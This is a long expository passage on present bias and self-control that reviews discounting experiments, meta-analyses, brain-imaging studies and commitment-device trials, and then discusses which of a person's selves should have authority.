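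Money is a poor substitute for pleasure in these experiments because people don't have to spend it when they receive it. Earlier studies often found present bias over money, but some participants may have chosen the earlier payment because they doubted that the experimenter would pay them in a month. When researchers made the later payment as reliable and convenient as the earlier one, most of the effect disappeared.

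Participants also varied widely around the averages. Augenblick and colleagues counted a person as present-biased if her β was below 0.99. By this standard, 56 per cent of participants were present-biased over effort and 33 per cent over money. Another 29 per cent were future-biased over effort, meaning they took on more work on the day than they had planned. A person's β for effort had almost no correlation with her β for money (−0.05), although a yes-or-no measure gave a correlation of 0.24 once the researchers added the later weeks. If a single impatient self drove both kinds of choice, the correlation should have been stronger, but there was so little present bias over money that the study could easily have missed a stronger correlation.

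Some participants may have cut back only because they turned out to be busy. But a person who expects unpredictable interruptions has reason to refuse to be held to advance decisions, and the participants who later accepted an offer to hold them to theirs had cut back more than those who declined.

The random draw may also have weakened the temptation to put off work. Each decision in week 2 had only a 9 per cent chance of counting, so participants who postponed the work could not be sure of avoiding it. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, deciding either two days ahead or just before starting. They showed far greater present bias when the consequence was certain as well as immediate.

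The Berkeley participants had also volunteered to wait seven weeks for their $100, so they may have been unusually patient. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022) tested 697 low-income high school students in China and found strong present bias for both money and food. They reported in the working paper that students took 7 per cent more money and 4.2 per cent more food on the sooner date when they decided on that date than when they decided in advance. Money may therefore be a better measure of temptation among people who have little money.

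### How large is present bias?

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all using the Berkeley study's method, in which people divide a total between two dates instead of choosing one. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and found more present bias, especially for rewards other than money.

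| Source | β for money | β for other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.89 (effort) |
| Imai and colleagues, before correction | 0.98 | 0.88 (effort) |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | 0.938 | 0.750 (all non-monetary rewards) |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the 2025 estimates are 0.905 to 0.972 for money and 0.643 to 0.857 for other rewards. Present bias was weaker for effort than for things people consume.

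The earlier exercise example illustrates these numbers. Exercise brings a benefit of 8 the next day, and δ = 1. The person plans to exercise if it costs less than 8, but on the day she exercises only if it costs less than 8β. With β = 0.938, she abandons her plan only when the cost is between 7.5 and 8, so she and her earlier self disagree only about close calls. With β = 0.75, the range is 6 to 8, and the conflict is much more common.

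Published studies may exaggerate present bias. Researchers who expect to find it may not write up a study that doesn't, or a journal may turn it down. This matters most for small studies. A large, precise study should come out near the true value, but a small one can miss by a lot in either direction. If the misses on one side go unpublished, the small studies in print will report lower values of β than the large ones. Imai and colleagues checked for this by fitting a line through the estimates:

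estimated β = a + b × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is, so *a* is the β expected from a perfectly precise study. Across all the studies, *a* was 1.00 and *b* was −1.45, so studies with a standard error of 0.1 reported a β of about 0.86 on average, while the most precise studies found almost no present bias.

For effort alone, *a* was 0.99, which would mean almost no effect. But this came from only 24 estimates in nine studies, and two other correction methods gave 0.90 and 0.93. Imai and colleagues settled on 0.90 to 0.93 for effort and close to 1 for money. They describe the selective reporting as modest.

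*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the 86-study analysis, used a method called trim and fill. This method estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the distribution, adds invented ones that mirror those on the other side, and recalculates the average. It raised β for money from 0.82 to 0.87. The corrected figure in the 2025 version is 0.938, so the corrected estimate of present bias for money is about half what it was in 2021. The 2025 version found no evidence of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards.

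None of these corrections can distinguish the effect of unpublished results from a real difference between small and large studies. If small studies tend to recruit people with more present bias, for instance, the line will slope the same way even if every result has been published.

Measured present bias also depends on how long "the present" lasts. Imai and colleagues found more present bias over money when participants received the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than when they received it later that day. They also cite an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. In many savings models, which use periods of a year, the present is much longer than this.

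### Hard sums that look like impatience

It is hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth, especially when the delay is several years. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) argue that this difficulty explains most of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money.

They gave 500 people two matching sets of 18 tasks. In one set, people compared a delayed sum, such as $50 in 12 months, with smaller sums available earlier. In the other, which they call atemporal mirrors, all the money was immediate, but one option was a sum such as "$50 shrunk 12 times". Each shrinking took off 4 per cent, so this option had a correct value:

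50 × 0.96^12 = $30.64

Participants in the mirror tasks had a chance of receiving what they chose, so mistakes could cost them money. Even so, they undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, so their valuations dropped too much at first and then too little, as a hyperbolic curve does. The pattern was 86 per cent as strong as in the tasks with delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta–delta formula to the mirror tasks, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also got a β of 0.85. An economist would normally read that β as clear evidence of present bias, but none of these rewards was delayed.

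People who made larger errors in the mirror tasks also tended to give more unusual answers about delays. The correlation between answers to matching problems was 0.34, which is high for this field. In another experiment with 645 people, Enke and colleagues asked participants after each choice how sure they were that it reflected what the payment was worth to them. Those who were sure discounted almost exponentially. Another group had 25 seconds to decide and saw the amounts or dates as arithmetic expressions, such as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" for $40. Their choices were more hyperbolic than usual.

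If this explanation is right, a person whose choices between sums of money look hyperbolic may have only one set of preferences and apply it badly. She would need help with the calculation, not protection from a rival self. The curves that researchers fit to such choices would not show that she has a separate short-sighted interest.

But this explanation doesn't cover everything, even for money. When Enke and colleagues delayed both payments by four or six months and kept the gap between them the same, people became slightly more patient, and their implied annual discount rate fell by about 4 percentage points. The equivalent change in the mirror tasks raised the rate by about 4 points, so arithmetic errors don't account for the fall. The fall is, however, much smaller than the shape of the curve would suggest.

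They also don't easily explain the results for effort and food. In the Greek and Tetris tasks, the gap between the two batches of work was always one week, and participants saw the same exchange rates both times. The only change was that one batch was now due. Choosing between an apple and a Mars bar requires no arithmetic, and nothing in the mirror tasks resembles a craving for a drug. Enke and colleagues suggest that complexity may distort choices about consumption too, but they haven't tested this.

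Among the Chinese students, choices about money also predicted smoking, drinking, body mass index and school performance better than choices about food did. The same impatience may affect all of these, or people who find it hard to value a delayed payment may also find it hard to judge other distant consequences.

### One value signal or two?

Fudenberg and Levine hoped brain imaging would help settle whether a person has one self or two. In 2004, Samuel McClure, Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen reported what looked like direct evidence of two systems. They scanned 14 people choosing between an earlier and a later Amazon gift certificate, each worth between $5 and $40. The scanner measured blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are more active. In some choices the earlier certificate was available that day, and in others both were at least two weeks away.

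Regions associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the certificates was immediate. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which people use for deliberation and planning, responded about equally to all the choices. When these parts were relatively more active, people tended to choose the later certificate. McClure and colleagues linked the reward regions to β and the lateral prefrontal and parietal regions to δ. In 2007 they found a similar pattern when thirsty people chose between squirts of juice, but it disappeared when every squirt was delayed by at least ten minutes.

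The scans could instead have shown a region that tracks value at every delay and has no special connection with the present. People value a reward more when it is near, so the choices with an immediate certificate also offered more value overall, which would make such a region more active.

In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested whether the brain's reward regions respond only to immediate rewards. They asked people to choose between $20 now and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months, and used the choices to work out each person's discount curve. They then compared the curves with brain activity. If the reward regions responded only to immediate rewards, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's valuations did. Instead, it fell at about the same rate, slowly in patient people and quickly in impatient people.

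In 2010 Kable and Glimcher repeated the experiment with some choices in which even the earlier payment was 60 days away. The same regions tracked the value of both immediate and delayed rewards, and they were not more active just because a reward was immediate. Contrary to what hyperbolic discounting predicts, many participants were just as impatient about waiting beyond the 60 days as they were about waiting beyond today. Kable and Glimcher suggested that people discount from the soonest reward on offer rather than from the present. The result fits the small present bias that later meta-analyses found for money, and it leaves little preference reversal in these choices for a second system to explain.

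Individual neurons in pigeons can also encode both the size of a reward and how long it will take to arrive. *Avian Emotions* describes recordings from these cells, which are in a part of the brain that researchers regard as the counterpart of the prefrontal cortex.

Scans can show that activity in a brain region accompanies a choice, but not whether the region contributes to it. To test this, Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. People chose smaller immediate rewards more often when the left side was disrupted, but not when the right side was. The pulses did not affect choices between two delayed rewards, or how attractive people found each reward when they rated it separately. The left lateral prefrontal cortex therefore seems to help people act on the value they place on a later reward, rather than produce that value.

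Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel had found something similar in 2009, when they scanned dieters choosing what to eat. Activity in a value region at the front of the brain reflected both the taste and the healthiness of the food in dieters with good self-control, but only taste in the others. The lateral prefrontal cortex was more active when dieters resisted a tasty but unhealthy food, and it appeared to influence the value region. In this account, more than one region helps shape a single value signal, so the account partly agrees with each side of the dispute.

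Different ways of controlling oneself also involve different brain regions. In *Restricting Temptations*, men could see a less-liked erotic picture immediately or wait for one they liked a lot. Every trial lasted the same time, so choosing the immediate picture didn't let them finish sooner. In one condition, the immediate picture stayed available throughout the wait, so they had to keep resisting it. In another, they could give up that option at the start. Resisting involved the lateral prefrontal cortex, while giving up the option involved an area further forward.

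### What anatomy leaves open

The dispute over value signals matters more for some models than others. Two systems with different discount rates would fit Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer well. Models of successive selves need only one system, because each self has a single ranking and the conflict is between Monday's ranking and Tuesday's. Ainslie's interests compete on a common scale of reward, so Kable and Glimcher's result supports his objection to brain centres with incompatible goals, but it isn't evidence against the interests themselves.

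Even clear evidence of two systems would not prove the existence of two agents. The brain uses many regions to recognise a face, but this does not make each region a separate observer. To count as an agent, a system would need something like preferences of its own that it pursues across different situations. The scans measured only how active each region was during a particular kind of choice, so they do not show this.

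It also would not follow that one system had authority over the other. Suppose people need the left lateral prefrontal cortex to turn down an immediate reward for a later one. Schelling's vain dieter presumably uses it when she refuses dinner with her friends. If magnetic pulses disrupted it for half an hour, she might sit down and eat. A scan of her refusing could look just like a scan of someone sensibly turning down a third drink, but it is much less obvious that her refusal should have authority over her wish to eat.

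The argument for favouring the planner over the doers was that the planner takes more of a person's life into account. That argument depends on how much of her life she considers, not on which part of her brain she uses, so it doesn't support favouring the deliberative regions as such. If the dieter has thought about next year and still wants above all to be thin, then on that argument her refusal has the same priority as the drinker's.

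## Does asking to be bound show which self has authority?

A person's own requests might settle which of her preferences have authority, which brain scans can't do. A smoker who pays a friend to keep her cigarettes from her seems to have decided the dispute between her present and later selves in favor of the present one. Anyone who then holds her to that decision, whether a friend, a ship's crew or an AI assistant, could claim to be following her judgment rather than their own.

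Standard economic theory doesn't explain why anyone would pay to lose an option. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) noted that models of hyperbolic discounting, temptation and dual selves all imply that people who choose to bind themselves may be better off. Economists have since offered commitment devices in many field trials, which show who accepts them and what happens to them afterwards.

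### Three trials in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with Green Bank, a rural bank on Mindanao, to survey 1,777 current and former clients and offer 710 of them, chosen at random, a new savings account. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of those offered the account, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed preference reversals were more likely to open the account, which suggests that some of them foresaw a conflict. The difference among men was similar but not statistically significant.

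Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher contract with the same bank in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine, and those who failed forfeited their deposits to charity. Only 83 (11 per cent) of the 781 smokers offered the contract signed it, and they deposited about a fifth of a month's income on average. In a surprise test a year after the offer, when no deposits were at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. That is a large effect, since only 9 to 15 per cent of the control group had stopped. But two-thirds of those who signed had failed the six-month test and lost their savings.

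A person can sincerely side with her earlier self and still give in, so failure alone doesn't refute the argument. But if she misjudged the contract when she signed it, her signature is poor evidence even of what her earlier self wanted. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, looked for such mistakes among 913 people on low incomes, also in Mindanao. About half were offered an account that required regular deposits, with a default penalty they set themselves, and 27 per cent accepted. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three times as much as an account like Green Bank's. However, 55 per cent of the people who opened the regular-deposit account defaulted, and the penalty was about a day's wage.

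Bad luck doesn't explain these defaults well. People reported emergencies at a rate of about 3 per cent a week, so defaults caused by emergencies would have been spread across the savings period, but 35 of the 63 defaulters made no deposit after the first. John suggests that they had chosen penalties too small to work. In the earlier exercise example, going means a loss of 6 today and a gain of 8 tomorrow. With β = 0.5, any fine above 2, charged on the spot, would get the person to go. If she thinks her β is 0.6, she expects going to feel like −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2, and agrees to a fine of 1.5. On the day it feels like −2, so she stays at home and pays. The contract leaves both the self who signed and the self who paid worse off.

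A person who knew her true β would insist on a larger fine or refuse to sign. John found this pattern among people with the same measured present bias. Those more aware of temptation were less likely to open the account, but when they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

John also compared how often people in other studies kept their commitments:

| Commitment | Accepted it | Kept it |
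|---|---|---|
| Regular deposits, with a self-chosen penalty | 27% | 45% |
| Savings lost on failing a nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% (at least one visit) |
| Bets on losing weight | only bettors studied | 20% |
| Money staked on never missing the gym for 14 days | 12% | 63% |
| Pay that depends on a breath test for alcohol | 32–49% | 63% |

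### Signing up to do more and to do less

People may also sign a commitment contract without wanting to restrain a later self. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more than the first, but 49 per cent chose it. When the target was 8 visits, 64 per cent chose the conditional payment, and when it was 16 visits, 32 per cent did.

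Carrera and colleagues also offered members the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. About three in ten accepted. Nearly half of those who took a contract to go more also took the contract to go less with the same threshold. Some people might have good reason to exercise less, but that can't explain why someone would take both. Nor can they have meant both contracts to bind their later selves, because no one can make at least 12 visits and also fewer than 12.

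One explanation is that people make random mistakes because contracts like these are hard to value. When few people want a contract, these mistakes inflate demand for it. If 5 per cent of people want one and everyone has a one-in-ten chance of choosing wrongly, 14 per cent will sign (4.5 per cent who want it and 9.5 per cent who don't). The other explanation is social pressure. Some people like to say yes, or assume a researcher would only offer something worthwhile. Exley and Naecker (2017) found in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* that demand also rises when other people can observe it.

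To separate insight from both, Carrera and colleagues needed a measure in which mistakes would tend to cancel out. They asked gym members how often they would go for a given payment per visit, and how much each payment scheme was worth to them. Someone who expects to go about 8 times should value an extra $1 a visit at about $8. If she values it at $10, the other $2 is what she would pay to get her later self to the gym more often. Carrera and colleagues left out the step from no payment to $1 a visit, because a general liking for incentive schemes would show up there.

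By this measure, members would pay an average of $1.78 for each extra visit by their later selves. So they did foresee a conflict, but those who valued extra visits most were hardly more likely to sign the contracts. Carrera and colleagues also showed some randomly chosen members their own past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This raised the amount they would pay to change their behaviour but made them 8 percentage points less likely to sign a contract to go more often. If signing reliably indicated self-knowledge, this information should have made it more common.

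Those who expected to go often thought they would do well under the contracts to go more and badly under the contracts to go less, so members had not simply misread them. Excluding the few who failed attention checks made almost no difference. However, the experiment cannot show how much of the demand came from noise and how much from social pressure, and over half of those who signed up to go more did not also sign up to go less. The $80 was also the researchers' money, and a smoker who hands over a fifth of her own monthly income is less likely to have done so by accident.

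She may still have other motives. One man told Giné and colleagues that he signed the stop-smoking contract because his wife had cancer and he wanted to save for her medicine. Savings accounts are even harder to interpret, because they can also protect money from relatives. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power spent more on items such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when Green Bank offered them the restricted account. If a woman locks up money to keep her husband from spending it, she isn't favoring one of her own selves over another.

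### Refusing to be bound

Even if asking to be bound showed that the earlier self has authority, refusing might not show that the later self does. People may refuse because they overestimate their chance of following through unaided. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of about 4,500 people in Mexico City who had borrowed against valuables, usually gold. Borrowers who don't repay lose the valuables, which are worth more than the loan. On average, borrowers put their chance of repaying at 92 per cent, but 44 per cent of ordinary loans end in default.

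One group of borrowers received the ordinary loan, which they could repay at any time within three months. A second had to repay in monthly instalments, with a small fee for paying late, and a third could choose either loan. Compulsory instalments cut defaults by 17.5 per cent and the cost of borrowing by 19 per cent, but only 11 per cent of those with a choice took them. The second and third groups differed only in whether borrowers could refuse instalments, so comparing them shows how instalments affected borrowers who would have refused them. DiTraglia and colleagues found no sign that these borrowers saved less money than those who would have accepted.

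Impatience is unlikely to explain the refusals, since borrowers would have needed a discount rate of over 1,000 per cent. DiTraglia and colleagues think that many refused because they didn't believe they would default, although the trial could not establish this. If so, they were not siding with a later self who would fail to pay, because they didn't expect to fail. The trial measured financial costs, however, so it doesn't show that every borrower would want instalments after considering everything that mattered to her. By contrast, DiTraglia and colleagues cite a study in which American payday borrowers wanted an incentive to avoid future loans but did not benefit from it.

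People can also refuse for the reason Strotz gave, that they don't know what they will want. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests that a choice between commitment and flexibility can reveal a person's motive. People who foresee temptation will prefer to be bound, and people who discount the future because it is uncertain will prefer to stay flexible. But the same person often faces both. Suppose that exercise costs 6 on an ordinary day and 20 on a day when she is ill, and that a contract would force her to go regardless. Without it, she never goes. Judged from the day before, the contract gains her 8 − 6 = 2 on an ordinary day and loses her 20 − 8 = 12 on a bad one. If p is the chance that she is ill, she should sign only if

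2 × (1 − p) > 12 × p

which means that p must be below one in seven. If she is ill more often than that, she will refuse, although she disagrees with her later self about ordinary days as much as ever.

An exemption for illness would solve this problem. Green Bank's account had exemptions for medical emergencies, a death in the family and moving away, but clients had to produce a document such as a hospital bill, and no document can prove a change of mind. Nearly half the clients were saving for a celebration. If one of them later decided she would rather spend the money on school fees, she still had to wait until she reached her chosen date or amount. John reports that of the 62 clients who had chosen an amount, only six reached it within a year.

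### Paying for release

That client might object to the restriction as sincerely as she once asked for it, and might pay to escape it. In the basic exercise example, going is worth +1 to the person the evening before, so she would then give up as much as 1 unit of utility to be bound. In the morning it is worth −2, so she would give up as much as 2 to be released. If willingness to give up more utility showed authority, the morning self would have the better claim. Commitment trials usually make their offer to the earlier self. John's account, however, let clients withdraw early if they paid the penalty, so defaulting there looks rather like buying release. Many defaulters may only have lost interest, but many people may also have signed without much thought.

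Someone could defend the earlier self's authority by saying that she is calmer or that she considers more of her life. These may be good reasons to favour her, but they would be equally good if she had never asked to be bound.

The self who asks to be bound also doesn't gain authority simply by asking before the temptation arrives. In the first hyperbolic example, the person could ask to be bound six days before the smaller reward is due, then ask to be released four days before it is due. Neither reward is available at either time. If the earliest request always won, the self who knew least about her later circumstances would decide.

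Approval after the fact is better evidence, because by then the person knows what the restriction was like. Two-thirds of the clients who completed John's savings plan put their names down for another. But these clients had succeeded, and they were asked after the sacrifices were over and they had the money. One woman in the stop-smoking trial passed her six-month test, recovered her savings and later relapsed. She told Giné and colleagues that she wasn't sure she would sign again.

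A request to be bound doesn't establish that a person has two selves, let alone which one has authority. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, a diner would pay to avoid a restaurant that serves burgers, although her preferences never change. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) similarly models present-biased borrowing with a single, time-consistent self, and notes that this removes the question of which self to favour.

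When noise, pressure and other people's claims are not the explanation, giving something up to be bound shows that a person expects to choose differently later and, at the time of asking, minds enough to make a sacrifice to prevent it. Schelling met that standard as a boy when he slept with too few blankets. If he had paid his brother to lock the spare one away, he would have known what he was asking for, since he had been cold the night before. His request would have been informed, sincere and repeated every evening, but it would not have settled whether his earlier self, in the warm room, should decide how cold his later self must be in bed.

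## Should the long-run preference count as the person's own?

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they prefer. This follows the principle of consumer sovereignty, which treats each person as the authority on her own good. Strotz ended his 1955–56 article by asking how the principle applies when a person's preferences depend on the date. He asked whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for a pleasure he wants today, and at which date someone is sovereign if she sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. Strotz thought that sovereignty had no meaning here because a person over time is many individuals, and economists have no agreed way to weigh one individual's pleasure against another's.

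He compared such a person to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The eldest divides each year's income, and he cares about all of them, but not equally. Every year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over, with favourites of his own. The one in charge can tie up the estate in a trust, or spend heavily on his favourites while he still can. Being the eldest gives him control of the money, but it hardly entitles him to speak for the whole family.

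Strotz would trust a person to divide her resources among future dates, provided that none of them was close. Mr Smith, deciding in the 1950s, could weigh the needs of the Mr Smith of 1960 against those of the Mr Smith of 1970 as well as anyone else could. Strotz would therefore let him bind himself, as long as the restriction began a couple of years later. Strotz worried about decisions that bring immediate pleasure but leave the person worse off later.

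In the beta–delta formula, this amounts to ignoring β, which doesn't affect a choice between two future dates. The long-run criterion extends this to every choice by judging a person's welfare with β set to 1. In the exercise example, exercising is worth −6 + 8 = +2 by this criterion, although the person values it at −2 on the day.

Hyperbolic discounting has no β to remove, so it is less clear how far in advance a preference must be measured to count as long-run. Suppose k = 0.2 per day and a person is choosing between 50 and a larger reward ten days later. If the larger reward is 100, she switches to the smaller one five days before it is due. If the larger reward is 60, she switches 45 days before, and if it is 51, 495 days before. From far enough ahead, she would choose to wait for even a slightly larger reward. The long-run criterion therefore gives a definite answer only if the beta–delta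 formula is roughly right.

### The case for the long-run criterion

O'Donoghue and Rabin used the criterion in their 1999 article to measure how much people lose through present bias. They evaluated each outcome from an imaginary earlier date, when the person has no decision to make and nothing immediate at stake.

One argument for taking the long-run standpoint is that a person holds something like it most of the time. If she plans to exercise on 30 June, she favours the plan every day before then and opposes it only on the day itself. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call this the preponderance criterion, which means following what she ordinarily chooses and disregarding the exceptions. A second argument is that she judges better when temptation is not in front of her.

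People's regrets also seem to favour the long view. In *Now or Later?*, a lecture on procrastination, Crawford (2014) observed that people often say they will quit smoking or start saving for retirement next month, but seldom say they plan to watch more television next year or borrow more on their credit cards. He offered one possible exception, John Maynard Keynes, whose last words, he said, were a wish that he had drunk more champagne.

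Crawford also described a 2007 study by Badger and colleagues of 13 long-term heroin addicts who were taking buprenorphine, a drug that reduces craving. The researchers asked participants how much money an extra dose was worth to them, with the dose to come either that day or five days later. Participants answered either just after their regular dose or two hours before it was due.

| When they answered | Extra dose today | Extra dose in five days |
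|---|---|---|
| Just after a regular dose | $50 | $35 |
| Two hours before a regular dose | $75 | $60 |

They knew they would receive the extra dose when they were not craving it, so their craving when asked should have made no difference. According to Crawford, most behavioural economists would say the dose is really worth $35, the value people gave in advance and without craving. Some libertarians would object to overruling the craving self, and economists outside the behavioural field would probably refuse to answer. He reminded his audience that "it was economists who got to define 'bias' here".

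The study also suggests that removing present bias does not leave a single long-run preference, so anyone who wants to defer to that preference must also decide which emotional or physical state to measure it in. People who valued the dose five days ahead still gave different figures depending on how they felt when they answered. Similarly, office workers in Amsterdam ordered less fruit for the following week when they were hungry.

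The number of moments at which a person holds a preference doesn't prove much about whether it is her own. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the result depends on what one counts. Counting dates favours the long-run preference, but counting the occasions on which people actually make such choices might favour the short-run one. The best situation in which to judge may also be a rare one. And the earlier selves' judgments aren't independent, because they all agree for the same reason, that the sacrifice is still in the future. If a person spends eleven months resolving to eat little at Christmas dinner, the repetition adds little evidence that she is right.

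The long-run self is also easy to confuse with the earliest self. *Internalities and Paternalism* (Rasmusen 2012) describes a "precommitment criterion", which gives the first self whatever it would choose if it could bind all the later ones. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi used this criterion in 2001 to argue for a large tax on cigarettes. Rasmusen's counterexample is a man who commits to climbing Everest without oxygen next year so he can boast about it at a party tonight. If the boast is worth 3 now and the climb is worth −4 later, then with β = 0.5 the first self gains 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and makes the commitment. The long-run criterion sets β = 1, which makes the plan worth 3 − 4 = −1, so it rejects the plan even though the man decided a year in advance.

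### What the earlier self cannot feel

Schelling asked how a bystander who could help should decide which self to side with. Daniel Read, who ran the Amsterdam snack experiment with van Leeuwen, later used much the same question as the title of a paper on the ethics of self-command, *Which side are you on?* (Read, 2006).

Schelling's hardest example comes from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump with a hot iron. Ahab knows what will happen if the wound is left untreated, but he begs them not to burn it. Schelling first thought the case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. He then came to doubt this judgment because he was not facing the pain himself, and so was deciding "with a fearlessness that makes my decision suspect".

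Gratitude has the same weakness. Suppose the patient recovers and thanks the sailors, who then tell him his other leg is infected and needs the same treatment. He might want to take back his thanks in case they treat it as consent. Schelling concluded that he did not know how to decide whether an hour of extreme pain was more than life was worth. He still favored the Ahab who wanted to live, but he called this taking sides and admitted that he kept to it only by no longer trying to compare the pain with the value of living.

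This weakens the arguments from detachment and from regret, because a person who is not in pain may be poorly placed to judge how much pain matters. This objection is less persuasive about cake, because most people have eaten enough of it to know what they are giving up. Sometimes the self in the moment knows less, as in another of Schelling's examples, a man freezing to death in the woods who is drowsy, feels no cold and wants to be left alone. Detachment is therefore a reason to trust a person's judgement only if it helps her understand the choice better.

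Bystanders also have an interest in which preference prevails. Schelling noted that he wrote about oversleeping only when he was awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed had no say. After he quit smoking, he preferred that other people not smoke near him. He also imagined an inhibited man whose true self emerges only when he is drunk, and who then enjoys terrifying his wife and children. Schelling would still help keep him sober. Protecting the family is an excellent reason to do so, but it has no bearing on which preference is the man's own.

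The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has worked with Thaler on policies that steer people towards better choices, shares some of these doubts. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, quote his suggestion that the doer's actions may be among the best experiences of a person's life. This could be true even if she would have chosen otherwise beforehand and regrets it later.

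### Too much self-command

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks writers on self-control have worried too much about weak wills. His *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (1991) divides the person into a rule-oriented self and an impulsive self, and avoids calling either one rational. His example of a rule-oriented self that grew too strong is Immanuel Kant, who ordered his servant to get him up at five every morning, even if he pleaded for more sleep. Kant also walked every evening, whatever the weather, slowly enough to avoid perspiring or breathing through his mouth. His biographer thought his rules eventually came to control him.

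Kant seems to have approved of this. He boasted that in thirty years the servant had never needed to wake him twice. If his settled, considered preference has authority, he was doing well. Cowen thinks Kant may have damaged his mental health, but that judgment relies on a standard that did not come from Kant's own long-run preferences.

With β = 1, the formula gives today's pleasure the same weight as tomorrow's, so a pleasure of 10 today outweighs a harm of 4 tomorrow. It therefore doesn't favour strict rules as such, and an extra hour in bed for Kant might easily have passed this test. But an economist who wanted to know what the hour was worth to him would probably have asked him at noon, when he was proud of getting up. Cowen's objection applies when people use the disciplined self's opinion to value every pleasure, including those that self dislikes.

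Foresight doesn't reliably identify the better self either. Elster had suggested that the authentic self is typically the one that plans ahead to restrain the other. Cowen replies with the sociologist Robert Merton's study of a radio appeal for American war bonds during the Second World War. Some listeners telephoned immediately to commit themselves before their inhibitions returned, so a briefly impulsive self was using a commitment device against a more cautious later one.

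The long-run self may also approve of an addiction. Cowen cites research from the 1980s on North Yemen, where nearly 80 per cent of people regularly chewed qat, a mild stimulant. Fewer than half of the heavy users were dissatisfied with the habit or wished to stop, so most of their long-run selves did not oppose the drug.

Cowen relies on argument and anecdote, as he says, and Kant is an extreme case. Cowen accepts that the rule-oriented self may need to win when alcohol or hard drugs are involved. He proposes balancing the claims of the two selves but does not say how to weigh them.

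### Counting every self

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. When this cautious standard is applied to the selves of one person, a change meets it only if no self objects. The extra saving in the earlier example can meet it, because both early selves save a little more and all three selves gain.

It cannot rank the options in the basic exercise example. Going is worth +1 to the person the evening before and −2 on the day, so each option is worse for one of the two selves. Compensation can sometimes solve this problem. Rasmusen describes a proposal by Jay Bhattacharya and Darius Lakdawalla for voluntary smoking licences. A licence would make the buyer's future self face high cigarette taxes, but would also pay that self enough to leave it better off overall.

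Even the Pareto standard depends on an assumption about how people value the past. The day after exercising, the person has the benefit and the cost is behind her. Choice experiments can't show whether she still minds the cost, because nobody can choose the past. Economists usually assume that each self is indifferent to what came before it.

Bernheim and Rangel tried doing without this assumption. They considered plans that a person settles by a single commitment, and asked which would remain acceptable whatever her later selves might feel about the past. Only the first self's favourite plan passes. It is acceptable because the first self would object to any change. Any other plan fails because the first self would prefer its favourite, and the later selves might also prefer to have had that past. The first self's preference is decisive only because that self has no past to have uncertain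 feelings about.

If the periods are short, the first self's preferred plan is close to the best plan under the long-run criterion. Suppose a person has £60 to spend, with β = 0.5 and logarithmic utility. Over three periods, the first self prefers to spend £30, £15 and £15, while the long-run plan is £20 each time. Over sixty days, the first self prefers to spend £1.97 on the first day and 98p on each later day, which is closer to the long-run plan of £1 a day.

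A bolder approach is to add the selves' interests together. Schelling moved towards it when he considered a patient who pleads every night to be allowed to die, and every midday is relieved that nobody listened. He thought it may be a mistake to look for the authentic self, since both may be authentic. The problem would then be how to treat two parties fairly. But he noted that "it is we and not they who are concerned with joint utility".

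In the exercise example, the total depends on who is counted:

| Selves included | Total value of exercising | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The evening before and the day itself | 1 − 2 = −1 | Skip it |
| The same two, and the day after | 1 − 2 + 8 = +7 | Exercise |
| The day itself and the three evenings before | 3 − 2 = +1 | Exercise |

The units are arbitrary too. Doubling every number for the evening self leaves her choices unchanged but raises the first total from −1 to 0. Tripling them raises it to +1 and changes the recommendation. Strotz foresaw this difficulty when he compared the selves to separate individuals.

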